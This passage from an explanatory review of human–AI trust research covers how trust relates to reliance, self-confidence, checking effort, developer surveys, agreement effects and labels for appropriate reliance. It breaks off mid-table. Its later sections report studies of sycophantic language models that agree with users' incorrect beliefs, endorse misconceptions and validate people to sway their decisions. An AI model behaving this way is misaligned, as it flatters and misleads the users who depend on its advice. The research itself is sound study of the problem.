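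Most trust questionnaires measure trust in "the system" as a whole, while experimenters record how people respond to particular pieces of advice. A doctor might trust X-ray software on collapsed lungs but not on fractures. How often she follows its advice in an experiment may then depend mostly on how many of the X-rays show fractures. The doctor's trust might predict her behaviour better if researchers asked about each suggestion separately, or recorded her decisions over many different cases.

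Questions that are too specific, though, can describe the behaviour they are meant to predict. One of Madsen and Gregor's statements, "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself", is close to a description of reliance. If people who agree with it also switch to the system's answer more often, the correlation may show only that they can describe their own behaviour. To test whether an attitude predicts behaviour, researchers have to keep descriptions of that behaviour out of the questionnaire.

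#### Differences between people and changes within a person

Patton's average describes differences between people, not what happens to one person's reliance when her trust changes. The two can be very different, as in this invented example of three people who use an AI system before and after an update.

| | Trust before (1–7) | Advice followed before | Trust after (1–7) | Advice followed after |
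|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 2 | 50% | 3 | 60% |
| Farid | 4 | 30% | 5 | 40% |
| Grace | 6 | 50% | 7 | 60% |

The correlation between trust and following advice across the three people is zero both before and after the update. Farid may know the subject better and need less help. But after the update, each person's trust rises by one point and each follows 10 percentage points more of the advice. A study that compared people only once would miss this connection. Most studies also give everyone the same system, so differences in trust may come more from temperament, or from how people use a seven-point scale, than from the system.

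Trust and reliance usually change together when the system or the situation changes. In the driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, the same 40 people drove under low and high risk. Under high risk, average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. The number of times people took manual control rose from about 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time they spent looking at a video instead of the road fell from 42% to 27%. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, so familiarity could have affected the results, but it would probably have increased trust on the second drive.

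Studies of automation reliability show a similar pattern. Patton found that trust and dependence consistently rose and fell with the system's accuracy. Patton and Wickens report that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. One might expect ratings and behaviour to rise at the same rate if they measured the same quantity, but the comparison depends on how researchers convert a rating and a frequency of use to a common scale. The factor of two is therefore less important than the fact that both rose.

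None of this shows that trust causes reliance. A more accurate system gives people a reason to trust it and a reason to use it, and they might use it for the second reason alone. Someone who sees a weather app get ten forecasts right may start following its advice about umbrellas without thinking about whether she trusts it.

#### Trust as a step between reliability and behaviour

Some researchers have addressed this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose extra false alarms lower trust by half a point and, among people who experience the same number of false alarms, each point of trust goes with 8 percentage points more compliance. The path through trust then accounts for a 4-percentage-point fall in compliance. If compliance fell by 10 percentage points in total, the other 6 would come through other paths.

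According to Patton, three studies have found that trust mediates the relationship between a system's reliability and people's dependence on it. In one of them, as Yamani and colleagues describe it, Chancey and colleagues (2017) varied a warning system's errors and the level of risk. They found that trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but did not find this mediation for reliance on the system's silence. Some studies also find strong direct links between trust and behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one by Yu and colleagues that measured trust by self-report.

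These results are the best evidence that trust matters to reliance in at least some settings. They are only limited evidence that trust affects reliance causally, because the experimenters controlled the false alarms but not the trust. Participants who noticed more of the false alarms might have both trusted the system less and complied less, even if neither caused the other. Mediation also does not show that trust and reliance are the same thing, because a variable can only be a step on the way to a behaviour if it is distinct from that behaviour.

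#### Better evidence for separate constructs

A weak correlation between trust and reliance does not settle whether they are separate constructs. Two trust questionnaires also correlate weakly, so by the same reasoning they measure separate constructs too, as Yamani and colleagues state in the title of their paper. That may be right, but it is then unclear which of the two constructs researchers are comparing with reliance. A strong correlation would not settle the matter either. Hunger, for example, predicts eating very well but is not the same thing as eating.

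A more direct test is whether something changes trust and reliance differently in the same people. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers eight times during each drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" This single question is less precise than a full questionnaire, but it is specific and quick enough to repeat. Trust fell as soon as the car began to swerve badly, but it took longer than monitoring to return to its earlier level. For a time, drivers apparently checked the car no more than before but still trusted it less.

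The difference in timing could partly be an artefact, because the researchers measured monitoring in one-minute blocks but trust only at set moments. This part of the experiment also had only about 20 drivers. Ebinger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether trust and monitoring really recovered at different speeds. A larger study that recorded both at the same moments could test this.

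## Why people rely on systems they do not trust

In Patton's review, differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much different people depended on a system. Measurement error may explain part of the rest, but people can also have good reasons to use a system they distrust, or to leave a trusted one switched off.

### Self-confidence

Someone deciding whether to use a machine can often do the task herself, so her choice should depend on what she thinks of both the machine and her own ability. Lee (1992) studied this choice in a simulated pasteurisation plant for *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Neville Moray supervised. Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to work by hand when they trusted it less.

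Suppose a tourist and a taxi driver each rate a navigation app, and their own knowledge of the city, from 0 to 10.

| | Trust in the app | Self-confidence | Difference | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist | 4 | 1 | +3 | Follows the app |
| Taxi driver | 8 | 9 | −1 | Drives from memory |
| Taxi driver during roadworks | 8 | 6 | +2 | Follows the app |

A taxi driver trusts a navigation app twice as much as a tourist does, but the tourist follows it while she takes her usual routes. When roadworks close those routes, she starts following the app too, although she trusts it no more than before.

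Patton ran three experiments on this idea. In the first, 155 students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching barcodes. An automated alert told them when to dispatch the truck, and made two errors in every 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for another block of trials. They made this choice twice, once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones.

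Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it twice did not trust it significantly more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence distinguished the groups better. It was highest among students who never chose the alert, lower among those who chose it once and lowest among those who chose it twice. However, students gave these ratings after the block for which they had made the choice, so those who had just worked by hand had more practice at it, which may have made them more confident.

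Students who first did the task by hand were also more likely to choose the alert when later given the choice than students who started with it. The gap between self-confidence and trust was about the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that working by hand first made the alert's benefit easier to notice.

The other two experiments used a harder task. Participants steered a ship on a screen and had to work out which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid could highlight suspicious ships, and in the final trials people chose whether to turn it on. In the second experiment, which had 50 participants with usable data, use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust and at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and subtracting self-confidence barely improved on trust alone as a predictor.

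The third experiment provides clearer evidence that use can change while trust stays the same. One group could choose whether to turn on the aid, first with two other ships on the screen and then with 15. Average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.21, but average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43 and use of the aid rose from 45% of trials to at least 70%. Patton recorded whether people turned the aid on, but they could do so without following it.

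Across the whole third experiment, use correlated 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. This difference accounts for about 10% of the variation in use, compared with 8% for self-confidence alone. Subtracting one rating from another also combines the random errors in both. To avoid this, Patton asked people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers predicted use less well, with a correlation of 0.24.

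Not every study supports Lee and Moray. Patton cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) in which trust affected reliance on an aid that was always present, but self-confidence did not. She suggests that choosing to turn a system on may differ from choosing to follow it. This is plausible, because someone who already has advice can combine it with her own judgement instead of choosing between them.

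### Workload and the effort of checking

People with too much to do may accept help from a system they would otherwise ignore. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on always-present automation when their task was harder, regardless of how much they trusted it. Earlier experiments with automation that people could turn off found no such effect.

Her own results suggest that people's use of an aid depends on which task becomes harder. In the truck experiment, harder barcodes reduced students' accuracy on both tasks but did not significantly change their self-confidence or their use of the alert. The alert helped only with the trucks, so students may not have seen it as a solution to their trouble with the barcodes. Adding ships in the second experiment made the automated task itself harder, and people turned on the aid in 52% of trials with five other ships and 63% with 20.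 By the end of a trial, the aid highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with five other ships and 62% with 20. People seem to have used it more because they needed it more, even though it was less accurate.

Checking an AI's answer takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh this effort against what they would gain. Across five studies, 731 participants worked on mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money participants could earn all affected overreliance. These results suggest that saving effort can be another reason for overreliance, besides the cognitive biases and misplaced trust that some researchers had blamed.

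A simplified version of the argument shows how someone can rely on a system she distrusts. Suppose she thinks an AI is wrong with probability p, an undetected mistake would cost her L minutes, and a check that catches every mistake takes c minutes. Checking saves time on average only if

pL > c

A programmer who thinks her coding assistant is wrong 30% of the time does not trust it much. But if each mistake takes only 10 minutes to fix later, she loses three minutes on average by skipping the check, so a five-minute check isn't worth doing. Her colleague thinks the same assistant is wrong only 5% of the time, but he works on a payment system where a mistake would take five hours to fix. He would lose 15 minutes on average by skipping the check, so he checks, and relies on the assistant less than she does even though he trusts it more.

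Recent survey answers are consistent with this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of the developers who used AI for development said they used it to write code in familiar areas, and only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Mistakes in familiar code are easier to spot, and mistakes in a live system can be expensive. But programmers may also spend more time on familiar code.

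People cannot always tell in advance how much effort checking will take. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 66% of developers said they were spending more time fixing AI-generated code that was "almost right". Code with one subtle error is harder to reject than code that fails immediately, and checking it may take longer than writing it.

### Stakes, time pressure and lack of choice

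Higher stakes usually make checking more worthwhile. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator took manual control more often when the risk was higher, although their trust also fell. But high stakes can also lead people to rely on a system they distrust if they have nothing better. A walker lost in fog may follow a phone map she considers unreliable because staying on the mountain overnight would be worse.

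Time pressure could also increase reliance on one system and reduce it on another that people trust equally. When people have little time to check advice, they may accept what is already on the screen. But if they have to open or switch on the system first, they may not have time to use it at all, as in Lee and See's example of busy operators.

Employers can require people to use a system, but this does not necessarily make them rely on it. If a company tells its programmers to open a coding assistant every morning, they can do so and then write all the code themselves. But if a hospital requires a scan for every patient its software flags, the decision to scan depends on the software, whatever the doctor thinks of it. It is debatable whether the doctor or the hospital is relying on the software in this case.

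Sometimes the alternative to relying on a system is to ask another person. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 75% of developers said they would still want to ask a person for help when they didn't trust AI's answers, even if AI could do most coding tasks. Asking someone is harder for a person who works alone, as Dr Brandt did on his night shift.

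Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed research on trust in automation and argued that the link between trust and reliance depends on circumstances like these. Trust has more influence when people are free to decide whether to use the system and can compare its performance with their own. It also has more influence when the system is complex or the situation is new, because people have less direct knowledge to rely on. Dr Brandt had little freedom and no way to make the comparison, so his trust could have little effect on what he did.

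Use can sometimes follow trust closely. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied people running a simulated industrial process, who could use its automation or take control themselves. Their second experiment, which had six participants, produced the highest correlation in Patton's review, perhaps partly because participants were free to intervene.

### Trusted systems that people leave unused

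Some participants in Patton's second experiment trusted the aid highly and had little confidence in themselves, yet never turned it on. Lee and Moray's account would predict the opposite. One possible reason is that the aid was off at the start of every trial, so people had to turn it on each time. This took very little effort, but they were already busy working out how the ships were moving.

Changing how one works can take effort. Patton cites Chavaillaz and colleagues (2016), who found that people tended to pick one level of automation and stay with it. In an earlier study by Harris and colleagues (1995), people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers did. Patton suggests this was partly because switching took the trained group less mental effort.

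People may also fail to notice how much a system helps them. The aid in Patton's second experiment raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who benefited more were not significantly more likely to use it. After each trial, participants learned whether their own answer was right, but not whether the aid's was. Hoff and Bashir had suggested that people struggle to decide when to use automation if they can't tell how much it is helping.

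People who trust a system may still have a reason to do the work themselves. A trainee radiologist who trusts the software might read every X-ray without it because she wants to learn. Conversely, Patton notes that drivers may turn on automation because they want to eat breakfast on the way to work, not because they doubt their own driving.

### Surveys of use and trust

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory that people use AI they distrust comes from surveys. In one of the largest, run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, developers reported using AI more and trusting it less in 2025 than in 2024.

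| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Currently use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Highly or somewhat trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Highly or somewhat distrust it | 30% | 46% |

Published figures for trust in AI output in 2025 differ. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes the official results, in which 33% trusted the output, including 3% who trusted it highly. Stack Overflow's blog reports a fall from 40% to 29%. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% "somewhat" trusted the output and another 2.7% "highly" trusted it, so the blog's 40% seems to leave out the second group. Its 29% probably does too. The better comparison is therefore a fall from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

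Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed its question about trust. Respondents chose the conditions under which they trusted AI output, instead of rating their trust in the accuracy of AI tools as they had in 2025. More than 87% had some trust in the output, compared with 31% the year before. However, someone who "somewhat distrusted" it in 2025 could say in 2026 that she trusted it for low-risk tasks only, without having changed her mind.

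The most common answer in 2026, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". This is a rather weak form of trust, and perhaps not trust at all in Lee and See's sense, because it involves so little vulnerability. Only 7% said they trusted AI for many tasks, including important work decisions.

#### How many people use AI and distrust it?

A survey can show that some people both use and distrust AI even if it reports use and distrust separately. A 2025 survey of developers who use Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, found that 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at most 12% could have distrusted the output without using the tools at least monthly, so at least 33% did both. The same calculation for Stack Overflow's 2025 figures gives at least 25%.

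Rising use and falling trust do not show that the same people used AI more while trusting it less. If 50 of 100 users trust a tool and 20 sceptics start using it, the share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 42%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people learning to code. Between 2024 and 2025, the share using AI rose from 63% to 73%, while the share trusting it fell from 49% to 37%. Adding a neutral answer option cannot explain the fall, because the 2024 survey already had one, which 23% of learners chose. The report, however, says that the option was introduced in 2025 and redistributed some of the answers.

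The respondents may not represent developers in general either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part in the Stack Overflow survey and the site promotes it mainly through its own channels. Programmers who have stopped visiting the site because they now ask an AI are probably less likely to answer.

#### Use is not reliance on a particular output

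Even a perfectly representative survey of use would not measure reliance. Suppose two programmers both report using a coding assistant every day. Jonas reads and tests all the code it writes and rewrites anything he doubts, while Kira pastes the code into her project unread. Jonas relies on the assistant for a first draft and would probably catch a mistake in it, but Kira relies on the code being right.

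General questions about trust create a similar problem, because people may be thinking of tasks they don't use AI for. In the 2024 survey, 45% of professional developers said AI tools were bad or very bad at complex tasks. A developer who thinks this might say she distrusts AI and still use it every day for simple functions that it nearly always gets right.

Researchers can ask people directly how much they rely on AI. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a research programme on software development, asks how often people used AI when they had a problem to solve or a task to complete, and separately how much they had relied on it at work, so the two answers can differ. But someone might report relying on AI a great deal because they open it for every task, and someone else might not realise how rarely they check its output. To find out whether their code depended on the assistant being right,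 a researcher would need to know what happened when it was wrong.

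## How agreement shapes trust

Agreement can lead people to trust a system even when they don't know whether it is right. Suppose Dr Costa always reads an X-ray before he notices the software's suggestion, and has never formed much of an opinion of the software. If its diagnosis matched his on 45 of 50 X-rays over the next month, he would probably start to trust it, even if he never found out whether any of those diagnoses was right. Because he reads each X-ray first, his trust would be a result of the agreement rather than its cause.

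People often have little to judge an AI's answer by except whether they agree with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. But as the paper points out, people who ask for financial or career advice may wait a long time to learn whether it was good, and many personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

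### Judging an adviser by one's own answers

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how accuracy and agreement affect trust in simulated human advisers. Participants glimpsed two boxes of dots, judged which had more, and then heard a recorded voice give an opinion. In one experiment, 46 people each had four advisers, who were right about 80% or 60% of the time and, independently of this, agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and they trusted the accurate advisers more. The other half got no such feedback and gave higher trust ratings to the advisers who agreed with them more often, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Accurate advisers still had somewhat more influence on this group's answers, though the effect was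 only just significant.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested the same idea with AI. They asked online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. The workers answered, saw a model's prediction and answered again, without learning the correct answers. The first 20 cases were ones on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. The model matched that answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group, but was 70% accurate in every group. Every group then saw the same predictions on 10 cases that people felt less sure about.

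On those last 10 cases, the 301 participants switched to the model's answer more often if it had agreed with them more often earlier. The switch fractions of the high- and low-agreement groups differed by about half a standard deviation. Participants also thought the more agreeable model was more accurate and reliable, and they trusted it more. Lu and Yin assigned the level of agreement at random, so this is good evidence that agreement increased both trust and reliance.

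Most people were confidently wrong on 6 of the first 20 cases. People put the most trust in the model with 100% agreement, but it could have helped them least because it made the same six mistakes. The model with 40% agreement was right on all six and made its mistakes on other cases, so it could have corrected every error the majority made if people had known when to follow it.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. How much people later relied on the model depended on this figure, and earlier agreement had no significant effect of its own. People who were told the model was 80% accurate still considered it more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with an accurate model may conclude that they are bad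 at the task and therefore rely on the model more.

Their third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced people's reliance on the model only if they had also been confident when they agreed with it. This result is weaker because the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups' levels of agreement comparable.

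*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) also predicted that agreement would increase trust and reliance, but found that it had only a limited influence. However, when participants received no feedback on outcomes, more agreement made them more confident in their predictions.

### When agreement is good evidence

It can be reasonable to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and an AI is right 73% of the time. If their errors are independent, 1,000 cases will divide up like this on average:

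| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 511 | 189 |
| Person wrong | 219 | 81 |

The person and the AI agree in 592 cases (511 + 81) and disagree in the other 408. The probability that the AI is right is therefore

if they agree: (0.70 × 0.73) / (0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27) = 0.511 / 0.592 ≈ 0.86

if they disagree: (0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27) = 0.219 / 0.408 ≈ 0.54

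A person who finds that the AI independently reached her answer should become more confident in that answer, because its chance of being right rises from 70% to 86%. If the two disagree, she has only a slight reason to prefer the AI's answer to her own.

It is harder to judge the AI as a whole this way. It agrees with her 59% of the time but is right 73% of the time. As Pescetelli and Yeung note, people who treat the rate of agreement as the adviser's accuracy will underestimate a good adviser unless they are always right themselves. Even a perfect AI would agree with this person only 70% of the time. If she knew her own accuracy, h, she could correct for this by rearranging the formula for chance agreement:

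AI accuracy = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

With h = 0.70 and agreement of 0.592, this gives an AI accuracy of 0.73. But if the AI became 10 percentage points more accurate, it would agree with her only 4 points more often. Over 100 cases, chance alone typically moves the agreement rate by about 5 points, so she could easily miss the improvement. If she were right half the time, she could learn nothing about the AI's accuracy from how often it agreed with her.

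A user would learn more about an AI's accuracy from cases she is sure about. If she is right on 95% of those, a 10-point improvement in the AI's accuracy raises agreement by 9 points. It therefore makes sense to give such cases more weight if her confidence is justified, but in Lu and Yin's first experiment, participants' confidence often was not.

### Shared errors

Agreement is much weaker evidence when the same things mislead both the person and the adviser. One of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers agreed with participants 80% of the time but was only 60% accurate. In 10 typical cases, the participant's first answer was right in 7. The adviser agreed, on average, with 5.5 of those right answers and 2.5 of the 3 wrong ones. The participant's first answer was therefore right in 69% of the cases where the adviser agreed (5.5 of 8) and 75% of the cases where it disagreed (1.5 of 2), so this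 adviser's agreement was a slight reason to doubt the answer.

Another adviser was 80% accurate but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, and rarely when participants were wrong. When this adviser agreed, participants were right 92% of the time. Someone who preferred the more agreeable adviser would have chosen the one whose agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer.

People and AI systems can easily share errors. If radiologists tend to overlook small clots, software that learns from their reports may overlook them too. If a radiologist then checks the software against her own readings, it will agree with her on the scans where both missed a clot.

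People can make a similar mistake when parts of an AI's advice agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people relied more on an AI when the advice it drew from different kinds of data agreed, although this agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. The paper notes that such sources may share a model, and therefore its assumptions and errors. It also cites earlier evidence that people can treat agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after researchers tell them not to.

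### When the AI adapts to the user

Language models can also agree with people because they adapt their answers to what users seem to believe or want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families.

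Suppose the 73% accurate AI from the earlier example becomes sycophantic, repeating the person's answer in half of all cases and giving its own in the rest. Agreement rises from 59% to 80%, but the AI's accuracy falls slightly, to 71.5%. Someone who judged it by agreement would think it had improved. When the two agree, the AI is now right only 76% of the time instead of 86%. Their disagreements are as informative as before, because they occur only when the AI gives its own answer.

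*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead her into false beliefs. Warning the user about sycophancy reduces the risk but probably does not eliminate it. Preventing the chatbot from making false statements is not enough either, because it can mislead her by mentioning only the true statements that support her view.

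#### Effects on trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People with the approving chatbot rated its capability and reliability 8% higher than the other group did, its moral qualities 9% higher, and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In a separate experiment, 804 people read an AI's response to an imagined conflict, and the corresponding differences were 6%, 6% and 13%.

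These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the difference in trust may partly reflect people's dislike of an AI that told them they were in the wrong. The paper's title mentions dependence, but the researchers asked only whether people intended to come back. Agreement can also raise trust without changing the user's mind. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust in an AI but hardly changed people's attitudes towards self-driving cars.

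#### Effects on decisions

Sycophancy can also change how well people use advice without much effect on trust. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students relied on the two about equally, but they followed bad advice from the sycophantic one more often and did worse on the task with it. They rated both as equally reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings.

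An AI can also affirm people while disagreeing with their answers. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, gave 462 working adults six questions comparing populations. The AI always recommended the answer the participant had not chosen. In half of the conditions, it also acknowledged the participant's perspective and called the first answer understandable. This multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 1.8 when the participant had been wrong and by 1.5 when the participant had been right, a difference that was not significant. The affirming messages were also more personal and somewhat longer, so the experiment cannot show which feature made them persuasive. But it does show that an AI can gain influence by validating people even when it disagrees with their conclusions.

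Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment has the advantage of a control group that made decisions without AI. Its 1,500 participants each completed 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting share prices. They said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither before deciding. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning.

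Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected AI advice to push such people further apart. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had a weaker effect, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

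This last result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people wanted to return to a sycophantic AI, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level of sycophancy with a higher one. People may like some validation but not an unlimited amount. They may also want it more after an argument with a friend than when choosing investments.

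Conlon and Schwardmann think users may expect some sycophancy and discount it, so only an unusual amount would mislead them. This would explain why participants still learned something from a biased chatbot. The idea is less reassuring for people like the students in Bo and colleagues' study, most of whom did not notice that one of their chatbots was sycophantic.

People may also return to a sycophantic AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total. In one three-week experiment, users became almost as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not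 because they thought its advice was better.

### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

The experiments so far mostly concern agreement with a person's answer or opinion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it.

Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, they gave advice like this:

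| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping commitments helps your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself |

After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that agreed with only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that agreed with both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that agreed with only their decision 29% of the time. The first adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Participants may have wanted to hear an alternative, but one based on something they cared about.

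Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. They could consult an adviser, let it draft a message for them to review, or let it act for them, for example by screening job candidates. Preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points compared with their earlier choices, from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both. None of the three advisers was a clear favourite for the new tasks. People may welcome a different opinion less when the AI makes the final decision than when a person does.

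Participants could also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of choices about consultation, 27% about drafting and 38% about autonomous action. Consultation and action are the fairest comparison because both used the same six tasks, while drafting used different ones. The difference between them suggests that many people would let an AI advise them on a task they would not let it carry out. People with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse an adviser for consultation or drafting, but not significantly more likely to refuse one for autonomous action.

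The 40% figure may not mean that people preferred an adviser who disagreed with them, because the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who cares most about other people, for example, might still stay at home to prepare for her presentation. The adviser that supposedly shared only her reasons would then have shared her decision too. Participants chose the two advisers who recommended the same decision for different reasons about equally often, so the experiment also does not show that people prefer shared reasons in general.

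All the choices were also hypothetical. No adviser drafted or did anything, and the researchers did not record whether anyone changed a decision because of the advice. The study therefore measured which advisers people preferred and what they were willing to let those advisers do, not how much they relied on them. A person might choose an adviser because she enjoys its arguments and still do what she had already planned.

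## When reliance is appropriate: bringing in who was right

Dr Dunne trusted the software, relied on it and agreed with it when she changed her diagnosis to a collapsed lung. Following the suggestion prevented a serious mistake if the lung had collapsed and caused one if it had not. Her trust, reliance and agreement would be the same either way. Researchers also need to know the correct answer to find out whether someone used advice well.

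### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

In a two-step study, the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers label these combinations in three ways, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Ten experiments took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

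| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
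| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Under the traditional view, the first answer doesn't affect the label. A wrong final answer counts as overreliance if the advice was wrong and as underreliance if the advice was right, and every correct final answer counts as appropriate reliance. Researchers can therefore use these labels in one-step studies too. But Dr Costa's reliance on the software would be labelled appropriate even though he had not yet looked at it.

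The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They count only the four combinations in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. Like Guo and colleagues, they leave out cases where the person and the AI initially gave the same answer. If the person then abandons that answer, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word. They also see an ethical difference between a person whom an AI persuades to give up a correct answer and a person who could not have solved the problem anyway.

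Cabitza and colleagues (2023) proposed the dominance view to study how much a technology influences its users, for better or worse. It covers all eight combinations, but its labels are easy to misread because "overreliance" means only that the person replaced their own answer with the AI's. "Beneficial overreliance" means that someone gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which most people would call relying well.

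All three sets of labels work best when a question has two possible answers. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung, but a doctor first writes "pneumonia" and the software suggests heart failure. If she changes her answer to heart failure, she has relied on the software, but the appropriateness view leaves the case out because her first answer and the software's were both wrong. If she keeps "pneumonia", the traditional view counts her as overrelying on the software, even though she rejected its advice.

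### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four combinations into two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = number of cases in which the person changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one / number of cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = number of cases in which the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice / number of cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

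At least two later papers misprint the formulas, so it is safer to take them from this source. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives a formula for RSR that always equals 1, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) labels both formulas "RAIR".

Suppose Nadia and Oscar each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, then see an AI's answers and may change their own. Working alone, each is right on 70 questions, and the AI is right on 80.

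| | Questions | Nadia switches | Oscar switches |
|---|---|---|---|
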